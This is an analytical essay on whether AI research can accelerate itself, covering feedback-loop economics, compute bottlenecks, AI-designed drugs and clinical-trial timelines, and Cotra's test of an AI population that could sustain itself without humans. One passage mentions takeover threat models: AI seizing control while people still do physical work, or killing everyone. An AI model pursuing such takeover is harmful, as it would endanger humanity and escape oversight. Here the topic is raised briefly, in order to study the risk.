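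They give about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that ten would. The first figure coincidentally matches their probability of acceleration. A one-off jump could therefore be enough for the predictor reading, if AGI is only a few years of progress away when the jump happens.

Greenblatt has argued that a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress while chips keep improving, and Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* credits him with the point. Suppose that growth in chips and staff alone would double software once a year, and that each doubling improves the AI researchers enough to produce another half a doubling. That half produces a quarter, and so on, which adds up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 doublings a year. For any feedback f below 1, the total is 1/(1 − f), so a feedback of two thirds triples the pace,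 but progress fades if the outside growth stops. At 1 or above, the loop no longer needs outside growth.

Greenblatt gives an example from the AI Futures Project's model in which the loop narrowly fails to sustain itself. AI makes a little over two years of progress in the year after full automation, while its multiplier on software research rises from 24x to 270x. These figures are compatible because the multiplier compares AI with people attempting the same research, and that research has become much harder by then.

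### Fifteen percent per point

Full automation hasn't happened yet, so a more immediate question is how strong the loop is while people are still part of it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to answer this using existing data. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, one that needs no growth in staff or chips, multiplies three quantities:

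return to research × effect of AI capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capabilities > 1

Each of these is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues use 1 for the first, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last, because making algorithms about 2.7 times more efficient adds around 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle one must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to increase research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

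Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

At 9% per point, the loop has a little over half the required strength. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6x for the same company gives only 3% per point, so the loop would have to be about five times stronger.

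The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year. If tenfold is right and research inputs still only triple, the return to research is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. The threshold could also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If this makes total research effort grow faster than threefold a year, without correspondingly faster algorithmic progress, the threshold is above 15%. The best guess seems to be that the speed-up is still too weak to sustain itself, but slightly better data could overturn that. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

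METR's later finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace doesn't show whether the speed-up would sustain itself if staff and chips stopped growing, because both were still growing at Anthropic. By the earlier arithmetic, even a loop at half the required strength could eventually double the pace by itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion from a different model. He argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop, because more chips or researchers can produce fast progress without one, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may at first be too slow to notice.

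The gain from one model to the next would be more informative. Anthropic's staff reported being about twice as productive with the best internal model in October as with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the newer model scored less than about five points higher, the productivity gain would exceed 15% per point. But this assumes the staff polls are accurate, and METR considered them very weak evidence. The loop is probably stronger now than its two-year average, but how much stronger is unknown.

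Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee AGI either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter for most other work, and think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the narrow ones in the near term. They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of model training until another part limits further progress, much as in Amdahl's law. A narrow AI could still find a breakthrough that led to broad progress, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, but nobody has shown that it would.

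### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The hypothetical laboratory's pace was proportional to √(labour × computing power), so a thousand times the labour would make research about 32 times faster with no new chips. Under another plausible rule, the pace is 2 / (1/labour + 1/computing power), and the same increase would make research just under twice as fast. The rules differ in how easily one input can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. This elasticity is 1 in the first rule and one half in the second. Forethought's model assumes 1, and its results depend heavily on that choice.

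Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power. Their estimates conflict, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms don't remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power an experiment needs but make the largest training runs more powerful in the same proportion, so experiments have to grow to match. If small experiments remain informative, labour can replace computing power much more easily. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

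One reply to the worry about experiments is that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and more research might improve these predictions. Davidson also pointed out in his talk that abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear and spend weeks analysing the results. Improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and the software around a model often don't need large experiments at all. These savings are real, but some can happen only once. For example, if bugs waste a third of a laboratory's experiments, eliminating every bug lets the same chips run 1.5 times as many useful experiments, but catching bugs can't add anything beyond that.

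In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how a company would do with fewer and slower researchers but the same total computing power. They argue that if you expect it to make much less progress, you should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more. This doesn't follow under the second rule, because a company with a thousandth of the labour would be about 500 times slower, while one with a thousand times the labour would be less than twice as fast. You could therefore expect the slow company to make very little progress and still expect little from automation.

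Fixed computing power could slow algorithmic progress even if experiments needed none of it, because some algorithms help much more in large models. The transformer, the design behind current language models, gives large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but relatively small ones when it uses little. If much past progress came from algorithms like this, estimates of r from a period when computing power grew rapidly are too high for a period when it doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead have found algorithms suited to larger scales because companies kept scaling up, and would look for different ones if companies stopped.

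Existing estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so Ho and Whitfill (2025) call for targeted experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. An AI company could give randomly chosen teams more staff or more chips and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper option, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

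Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that if the software loop is too weak to sustain acceleration, acceleration might still come from AI that improves chips and builds more of them. Those loops take longer, though, and run into limits on power and chip supply.

### Ten times faster in eighteen months?

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. The September paper gave the idea unusually prominent support, since the group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Davidson. They claim only that there is a coherent way an intelligence explosion could happen and that preliminary evidence is consistent with it, not that it will happen. They also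 accept Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

Chan and colleagues begin by estimating the size of the potential AI workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate around 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for roughly a day of human work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. This assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's models.

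They then consider four things that might hold back such a workforce:

- **Diminishing returns.** Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1.
- **Computing power and data.** The evidence on experiments is mixed. AI can generate its own training data where a program can check the answers, but fields like biology may need slow and expensive feedback from the real world.
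- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** In theory these needn't prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, but nobody has good data on which tasks they will be.
- **Slow processes.** Training a leading model can take three months or more.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at its estimated level and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. They use averages across the three areas, which imply an r of about 1.4. The first doubling of software takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so the nine doublings needed to reach a tenfold pace take about 17 months.

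The speed of this explosion also depends on the assumption that doubling the research workforce makes software progress about 2.6 times faster. This is odd, since the paper warns that additional researchers may duplicate each other's work. Forethought's median assumption is that doubling the workforce makes progress 1.23 times faster. With that figure and the same r, each doubling of software performance would take 94% as long as the last, and progress would take about six years and forty doublings to become ten times faster. Software would by then be roughly a trillion times better, which is about the most improvement Forethought thinks is possible. (Forethought's own forecast is faster because it starts with the one-off jump.) An r above 1 is therefore compatible with an explosion that takes eighteen months and with one that reaches the limits of software improvement before it gets very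 fast.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

The futurist Ramez Naam objects to this assumption about extra researchers. In a September 2026 guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, he had already argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, and to become superhuman in fields like formal mathematics, where a computer can check every answer. He doubts this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

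Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's data on its own research. Without human help, OpenAI's models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could reach the same rate on METR's coding tasks that would take a person three hours. Naam acknowledges that the models and tasks are different, but the gap is still large. OpenAI's token use per researcher also rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments for each researcher rose only 1.6-fold.

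The last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had a limited number of chips for running experiments, and the extra tokens may have gone into choosing better experiments or analysing them more carefully. But if AI labour could easily replace computing power, one would expect 124 times the tokens to have had a more visible effect.

Naam's estimate that the loop needs to be 5 to 10 times as strong is much more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues' figures, which imply that it needs to be less than twice as strong. Much of the difference may come from different estimates of how much AI currently helps. Putting Greenblatt's lower estimate into Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a factor of about five, at the optimistic end of Naam's range.

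In a second post, in October, Naam argued that running millions of AI researchers in parallel would mainly help solve many problems faster, and would do much less to help solve harder ones. Doubling output takes four times as many agents if output grows with the square root of their number, and 1,024 times as many if it grows with the tenth root. The clearest experiments with large teams of agents, he says, show even weaker returns, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same small gain or less. Returns that weak can't sustain an acceleration if every doubling of software needs a fixed percentage more research than the last.

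One counterexample is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics that OpenAI says it solved by running about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Naam replies that the number of agents doesn't show how much the last 9,000 contributed.

Naam is probably right that Chan and colleagues' 2.6x is too high for additional copies of the same model. But the loop doesn't only add copies, because each generation of AI researchers is also smarter than the last. Forethought and Chan and colleagues both convert the extra ability into an equivalent number of copies. Chan and colleagues call their version of the conversion "potentially questionable", noting that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, Naam's evidence about copies is correct but less important, since improvements in ability would add more than these conversions imply. The experiments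 he cites used existing models, so they don't measure what a better model would add.

### Learning only between versions

Another objection, from a commenter discussing Greenblatt's argument, is that even full automation would bring little or no speed-up. The commenter argued that language models can think perhaps 200 times faster than people, but acquire deep skills only when a company trains a new version. Research often requires learning one thing before you can start on the next. If each step has to wait for a new model, fast thinking in between doesn't help much, because the model can only reason with the skills it already has.

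On this view, AI could take over all research and still make progress at about the human pace. The commenter would call that AGI, but would apply the term to the whole automated process of building one model after another, not to any single model. Much of today's speed-up would disappear once computing power stopped growing so fast. A breakthrough that let models learn quickly could start a rapid acceleration at any time, and the commenter put the chance of this by 2032 or 2033 at 50%.

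Greenblatt replied that this sounded like AI that could automate perhaps 98% of AI research but not the search for new methods. He thinks an AI able to do everything within the current approach would have to be at least fairly good at finding significant advances, and could use them to overcome its own weaknesses. He also expects a large speed-up from full automation even without a self-sustaining loop. The commenter maintained that the AI could do all of the research, including inventing new methods, but would be slow at the parts that require learning.

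How much this matters depends on how quickly a company can get new skills into its models. Davidson's talk gives a partial answer. If AI researchers made training 10,000 times more efficient, the company could train its next model for one month instead of three and still get a 3,333-fold improvement. Fine-tuning is faster still, and often uses less than 1% of the original training's computing power. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining time to their model, their results hardly changed, but they assumed that training could get shorter as quickly as progress sped up. That assumption fails if deep skills need long training runs.

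The time between generations also limits how fast a self-sustaining loop can go. In Burtsev's model, if each generation amplifies an improvement 1.5 times and takes six months, no amount of extra research effort can make the improvement grow faster than 1.5 times every six months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time per generation rapidly approaches zero.

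Greenblatt seems right that a system able to invent new methods would have a good chance of finding faster ways to learn. Still, the commenter's scenario is coherent. In it, the first AGI arrives with a multiplier of about one, so anyone waiting for a large multiplier as the warning sign would miss its arrival.

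## Drug development: research that waits for experiments and patients

Suppose the feedback loop sustains itself and a laboratory makes ten years of AI progress in one year. A year-long drug trial that started at the same time would only just be finishing. Medicine is a good test of whether faster AI research also makes other research faster, because it combines work that AI does well, such as analysing data and designing molecules, with experiments on living bodies that more computers can't speed up.

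### How much of the work AI takes over

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research in any field as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. For a fixed research budget, the pace of progress rises by a factor of

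[ s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ × λ^(−b) + ρ × (1 − s) ]^(−1/b)

- γ is the share of research tasks that machines of any kind do at the start.
- ρ is the fraction of people's present tasks that people still do afterwards. If AI takes over 90% of them, ρ is 0.1.
- λ is how many times more productive the machines become.
- s is the share of the budget that goes on everything except staff at the start.
- b is the strength of the bottlenecks, from 0 to 1. At 1, doing one task brilliantly can't make up at all for doing another badly.

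The first term in the brackets represents the machines' work and shrinks as the machines improve. The second represents the work left to people and shrinks only if AI takes over more of that work.

In his main examples, Jones sets s to a third, based on American and OECD spending figures, and γ to a half. He sets b to a half as well, because an earlier study he co-wrote found bottlenecks of about that strength in the median of several hundred scientific and technological fields. (That study compared teams with different people, not different machines, so applying it to AI is a leap.)

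If machines become infinitely good at what they already do and take over nothing new, the formula gives (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25. By Amdahl's law, removing a third of the work gives only a factor of 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 comes from hiring 1.5 times as many people with the third of the budget that the laboratory no longer needs to spend on machines.

The same assumptions give these results when AI also takes over some of people's tasks:

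| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Machines 100 times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0x | 2.25x |
| 25% | 3.4x | 4x |
| 60% | 9.8x | 14x |
| 90% | 59x | 225x |

Jones counts AI as transformative for a field if it speeds up progress there tenfold, because the industrial revolution raised economic growth by a factor of 10 to 20. Even a very intelligent AI has to take over about half of what human researchers do to reach that speed.

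Jones applies this result to the "powerful AI" that Anthropic's Dario Amodei described in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He concludes that even this system wouldn't be transformative if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer. He expects that superintelligence could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, but drug development or particle physics perhaps only modestly. The gains would also tend to shrink over time if ideas get harder to find. For health as a whole, researchers would have to overcome many diseases at once, because a person whose cancer is cured can still die of heart disease.

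Jones doesn't estimate his parameters for drug development, so the model can't yet be used to estimate how much faster drug development would go. The model measures progress per dollar and lets a laboratory move money to whatever is slow. Money can pay for more trials, but a trial that follows patients for a year still takes at least a year. The model therefore probably describes how many drugs researchers finish each year better than how long each drug takes.

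### A pill for psoriasis and a pill for scarred lungs

Two drugs show how far AI drug design had progressed by 2026. Zasocitinib, which BioSpace describes as designed with AI, is a pill for the skin disease plaque psoriasis. In September, Takeda announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accepted its application for approval, with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027. The drug had met all its main goals in two phase III trials, which are large trials that compare a drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. According to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*, 33% and 25% of patients on zasocitinib in the two trials had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against about 1% on placebo. The protein it blocks was already a known target, and a rival drug that blocks it is on sale, so AI contributed a better molecule rather than a new idea about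 the disease.

Insilico Medicine used its AI software to pick a protein called TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks TNIK (Insilico Medicine, 2026). In July 2026 the company announced a phase III trial in which 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Even if every patient had joined on the first day, the full results could not come before July 2027. The chief executive said rentosertib would be "the first and only of its kind" if it outperformed existing treatment and changed the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

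The evidence for it is still thin. In the earlier phase IIa trial, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, those on the highest daily dose, taken all at once, could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 patients. AJMC reports that the investigators called for longer trials in larger and more varied groups of patients.

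Most of the field is behind these two, at an early stage. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites an analysis presented at a 2026 cancer conference that counted 117 AI-enabled treatments in human trials. Of these, 60 had completed phase I, which mainly tests safety, and only 8 had completed phase II, which looks for early signs that the drug works. In 2025, members of the rentosertib team wrote in *AI Meets IPF* that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing. Zasocitinib may have changed that, depending on how much of the discovery AI must do for a drug to count.

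### A hundred times faster, and still four years

Zasocitinib's history gives real durations for the late stages. BioPharma Dive reports that Takeda agreed to buy the drug in December 2022, after its previous owner had announced success in phase II. Takeda reported the main phase III results three years later, and the FDA's decision is due about 14 months after that. For the early stage, Insilico Medicine gives 2.5 to 4 years as the traditional time for finding a molecule good enough for formal safety testing, with a midpoint of 39 months. A composite project with these durations, in which all of discovery becomes 100 times faster, looks like this:

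| Stage | Usual time | With discovery 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | 39 months | 12 days |
| From phase II success to phase III results | 36 months | 36 months |
| From those results to the approval decision | 14 months | 14 months |
| Total | 89 months | about 50 months |

A hundredfold speed-up in the computational part thus makes the whole process less than 1.8 times faster. Even this estimate is too high, partly because it leaves out the animal safety tests, phase I and phase II that a real drug goes through after the candidate is found. If these took another four years and AI didn't shorten them, the gain would fall to about 1.4x.

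Discovery also requires lab work. Insilico still makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per project, and says finding a candidate takes 12 to 18 months. Using 15 months, the middle of that range, instead of 12 days also gives a gain of about 1.4x, even without the missing stages.

Insilico's pipeline looks as you would expect if discovery speeds up and trials don't. The company has been building its AI platform since 2014 and has nominated 31 drug candidates. Thirteen have permission for human trials, and one has reached phase III.

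### What a speed multiplier misses

Better AI might do more for medicine by picking drugs that work than by picking them quickly. Suppose a company tries one drug after another against a disease, each attempt takes the 89 months above, and one attempt in four succeeds. On average it needs four attempts, or about 30 years, to get a drug that works. (This overstates the time, since many failures stop early.) Now let AI improve either the speed of discovery or the odds:

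| | One attempt in four succeeds | One in two succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | 30 years | 15 years |
| Discovery 100 times faster | 17 years | 8 years |

The success rates are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on their exact level. Doubling the success rate halves the wait whatever the starting rate, while a hundredfold speed-up in discovery cuts it by slightly less than half. Including the missing animal tests and early trials would widen this gap, because the added time reduces the proportional gain from faster discovery but not the gain from better odds. Measuring only the time from idea to decision for each drug would show no improvement from better odds.

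It's too early to know whether AI is delivering this gain. A completed trial may have failed, and eight completed phase II trials would be too few to compare with the usual success rate anyway. Faster AI research also wouldn't automatically produce the gain. Learning to write better training code doesn't enable a model to predict which molecules will harm the liver, and the data it would need for that come from slow experiments.

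### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei, who worked in biology before AI, accepts that intelligence alone isn't enough. He lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent AI:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
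- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that extra intelligence barely improves predictions.
- People impose constraints, including laws, habits and the requirement not to harm anyone.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

He nevertheless guesses that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the first 5 to 10 years after it exists. In a later interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he still put such AI a few years away, so the slow progress of drugs in 2026 isn't evidence against his guess.

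He imagines the AI as a "virtual biologist" that invents methods, designs experiments, and has lab robots or people carry them out, rather than as a tool for analysing other people's data. He claims that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made perhaps once a year, often new ways to measure or alter living things. Examples are genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

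Amodei suspects that a shortage of talent limits such discoveries. The same few people often make several of them, sometimes on small projects that nobody thought promising. The bacterial system behind CRISPR had been known since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes. Many of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so a large number of brilliant AI researchers could work on them in parallel. Amodei guesses that the discoveries would then come at least ten times as often.

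He stops at ten because some experiments have to happen in sequence. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both are at least a hundredfold speed-up, but the second leaves less time for successive experiments. If a round of experiments takes a year, nobody can do five rounds in one year, but with enough researchers each round could cover a hundred times as many questions.

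He also expects intelligence to make it possible to get around the limits over time, so a step that seems unavoidable in the first year may be unnecessary by the fifth. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, build instruments that collect the missing data, or design trials that need fewer people or less bureaucracy.

### Can a drug get through in a year?

Amodei's timetable depends on clinical trials becoming much shorter. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, because only a huge trial can distinguish a small benefit from chance. Statistics support this part of his argument. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many. Regulators also move faster when a benefit is obvious. They approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks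 two months would have been enough. He assumes that developing a drug could take about a year from start to finish, which would leave time for several rounds of learning within a decade.

Zasocitinib is a problem for this argument. It works very well, and the difference from placebo was clear after 16 weeks, yet more than four years will have passed between its phase II success and the FDA's decision. The late trials had to show more than that the drug works, so they ran to 52 weeks to see whether patients' skin stayed clear, compared the pill with an existing drug, and supplied data from nearly 3,000 patients. A strong effect doesn't reduce the number of patients needed to find rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, the true risk could still be about 1 in 1,000.

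COVID vaccines were also unusually easy to test quickly, since in a pandemic many unvaccinated volunteers catch the disease within months. Lung scarring progresses more slowly. Rentosertib's patients took the drug for 12 weeks in phase IIa and will take it for 52 weeks in phase III. Those 64 weeks exceed Amodei's year, even without counting discovery, safety tests or recruitment. If each new drug needs four years of late trials, only two rounds fit into a decade, and researchers learn most of what the second round teaches them too late to use it within that decade.

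The evidence about talent is also weaker than it looks. CRISPR's usefulness is obvious now, but a researcher in the 1980s would have had to pick it out of thousands of other curiosities, many of which never proved useful. Amodei also mentions that promising ideas, including mRNA vaccines, waited years because other scientists didn't support them. More geniuses wouldn't necessarily fix that, because someone would still have to decide whose experiments to fund.

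*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, makes a related criticism of the "country of geniuses". People will still face barriers when they try to put ideas into practice, and the world has already added many researchers, which complicates the usual prediction that more researchers bring more growth.

Other readers think Amodei is too cautious. They argue that AI could put more thought into a single obstacle than civilisation has spent on any subject, and that it's hard to be confident AI wouldn't find a way round. That's a fair point about any particular delay, but a tenfold compression requires finding ways round nearly all of them soon.

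### Which waits could shrink

Zasocitinib's late development took 50 months. Its longest reported results are from week 52, so observing patients would have taken about a year if every patient had started at once. The other three years or so went on things like planning the trials, recruiting patients, analysing the data, preparing the application and waiting for the review. Much of this isn't biology, which is the best reason to take Amodei's optimism seriously. Without those three years, and with near-instant discovery, the 89-month project would take about 12 months, which is more than seven times faster.

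Smarter research could plausibly remove some of that time. Better laboratory tests could reject bad candidates before they reach patients. Several drugs for one disease could share a single placebo group, and AI could help select patients whose disease is progressing quickly, so any benefit shows up sooner. But testing ten times as many drugs would still require many more volunteers, and for a rare disease there may not be enough.

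The follow-up itself is different, because nobody can observe the effect of a year's treatment in less than a year. Researchers can only look for an earlier measurement that predicts the result, such as the level of a molecule in the blood after 12 weeks that predicts the condition of the lungs after 52. They then have to check the prediction against patients followed for the full time. Old trial records may be enough if the new drug works like earlier ones, but a drug with a new mechanism could change the blood marker without helping the lungs. Drugs against ageing are the extreme case because ageing takes decades, and Amodei names reliable markers of ageing as perhaps the most important thing missing.

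Other delays exist because people have decided they are worth it. The FDA gave zasocitinib a priority review, which is faster than its standard one, and could in principle also require less evidence. If regulators approved drugs like rentosertib on 12-week results, patients could start taking them at least 40 weeks sooner, including drugs that a 52-week trial would have shown to be useless or harmful.

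## Energy, chips and factories: the test of a self-sufficient AI population

AI also depends on people doing slow physical work, such as building and repairing the power plants, chip factories and data centres it needs. Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who judged that Anthropic had crossed its twofold threshold, has proposed a milestone based on this dependence. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems that, together with their chips, power supply and robots, could make copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

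A self-sufficient AI population would need robots to repair and eventually replace everything that keeps its chips running. At first the AIs could multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but those gains would run out. They would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Cotra thinks they would also need new science to keep growing as their materials and energy sources ran short.

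Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI because today's models are already fairly general and fairly intelligent, so the term is easy to water down. The AI policy writer Dean Ball had recently claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra disagreed, since the model couldn't run a profitable vending machine, but she didn't find the dispute very interesting. People interpret phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" in very different ways. They are less likely to misunderstand the question of whether AIs could keep the power on without humans.

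Her other reason is that she studies whether AI could take over the world. AI that killed everyone while it still depended on people would also destroy itself, and AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* calls such an attack suicide. But Cotra admits that AI might seize control while people still did key physical jobs, so self-sufficiency could come too late to serve as a warning.

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, uses a similar idea to define AGI. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* quotes his definition, which is AI powerful enough to continue civilisation independently if all humans disappeared and the AI was put into a robot body. Buterin's test concerns what the AI can do, while Cotra's also requires the robots and factories to be in place. An AI that could run a power station but wasn't connected to one might pass his test but not hers. Cotra considers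 the extra requirement an advantage because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate within a couple of years of being able to, and thinks anyone who disagrees has a real disagreement with her about the future.

### Taking away the machines, or the people

A research multiplier can't show whether AI is self-sufficient, because it measures how much research would slow without the AI, whereas Cotra's test is about what would happen without people. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, she illustrates the difference with farming. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but by 100% without people, because the tractors would sit idle.

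In the same way, a tenfold multiplier means that taking AI away would cut the pace of research by 90%. Taking the people away might still cut it by 100%. Cotra defines three thresholds for how a sector would do without people:

- **Adequacy:** the machines can make at least some progress by themselves.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing all the people.
- **Supremacy:** the sector would do better without people, as in chess, where a human partner only gets in the computer's way.

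She applies these thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, which is the chain of chips, factories and power plants behind AI. OpenBrain, the company in AI 2027, has a multiplier of 10 in June 2027, and losing its human staff would halve its pace, so it is past parity in research. But if the workers at its power stations and chip suppliers all died, its research would soon stop. The same would be true at a multiplier of 1,000, so no multiplier is large enough to prove self-sufficiency.

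Cotra expects success in research to lead to success in production. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy, although today's agents would probably get stuck within weeks if left alone. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots and make chips, from far less data. The main remaining work would be building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

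This is a version of the predictor reading, and it depends heavily on those AIs learning physical skills quickly. In January, Cotra forecast that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. If AIs take about five years to reach supremacy in research, that leaves roughly another five for the physical work.

### Bad bodies or bad brains?

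Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks ten years is far too short. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, he gave less than a 10% chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but disagree about why. Cotra suspects the main problem is that the AI controlling them isn't good enough yet. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, while a robot prototype might need repairs after a few days. Six years earlier, Lee had written about small pavement delivery robots that seemed to work well. He had expected them to be everywhere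 soon, but they still aren't.

Lee's other worry is knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on that knowledge, because automating chip production is so profitable, or that the AI would learn by trial and error. The profit motive seems much stronger for chip production than for delivering lunches. But it applies less to the many obscure suppliers further up the chain, where Cotra's argument relies on general-purpose robots.

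She would like somebody to count how many people AI needs and track how the number falls. She guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. Lee thinks AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, but that it would still need many people because the work is so spread out. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

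### Two objections about energy

People who say energy will hold AI back may mean that a shortage of power and chips limits the research multiplier, since research needs experiments that use both, or that it limits what advanced AI can do in the world once it exists. Evidence for one claim may not support the other.

The claim about research depends on whether labour can replace computing power, which nobody has settled. Suppose AI has multiplied a laboratory's labour by ten, and a power shortage then halves its computing power. If the pace of research is √(labour × computing power), it falls by about 29% whether or not the laboratory uses AI, so the multiplier stays at √10 ≈ 3.2. In that case, the shortage can delay AGI without reducing the multiplier. If the pace is instead 2 / (1/labour + 1/computing power), the shortage cuts the multiplier from about 1.8 to 1.4.

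The claim about the wider world depends on how long it takes to build things and how capable robots are. A laboratory might reach AGI next year on the chips it already has and then wait decades for useful robots. Or it might be so short of chips that AGI takes twenty years. By then capable robots might be cheap, and the economy would change almost immediately after AGI.

Current figures suggest that AI will use only a small share of the world's electricity over the next few years, but that it is hard to build and connect the equipment fast enough. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts (a large nuclear reactor produces about one). In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency projects 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of world demand. The agency's newer World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026,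 puts the 2030 figure at 1,000.

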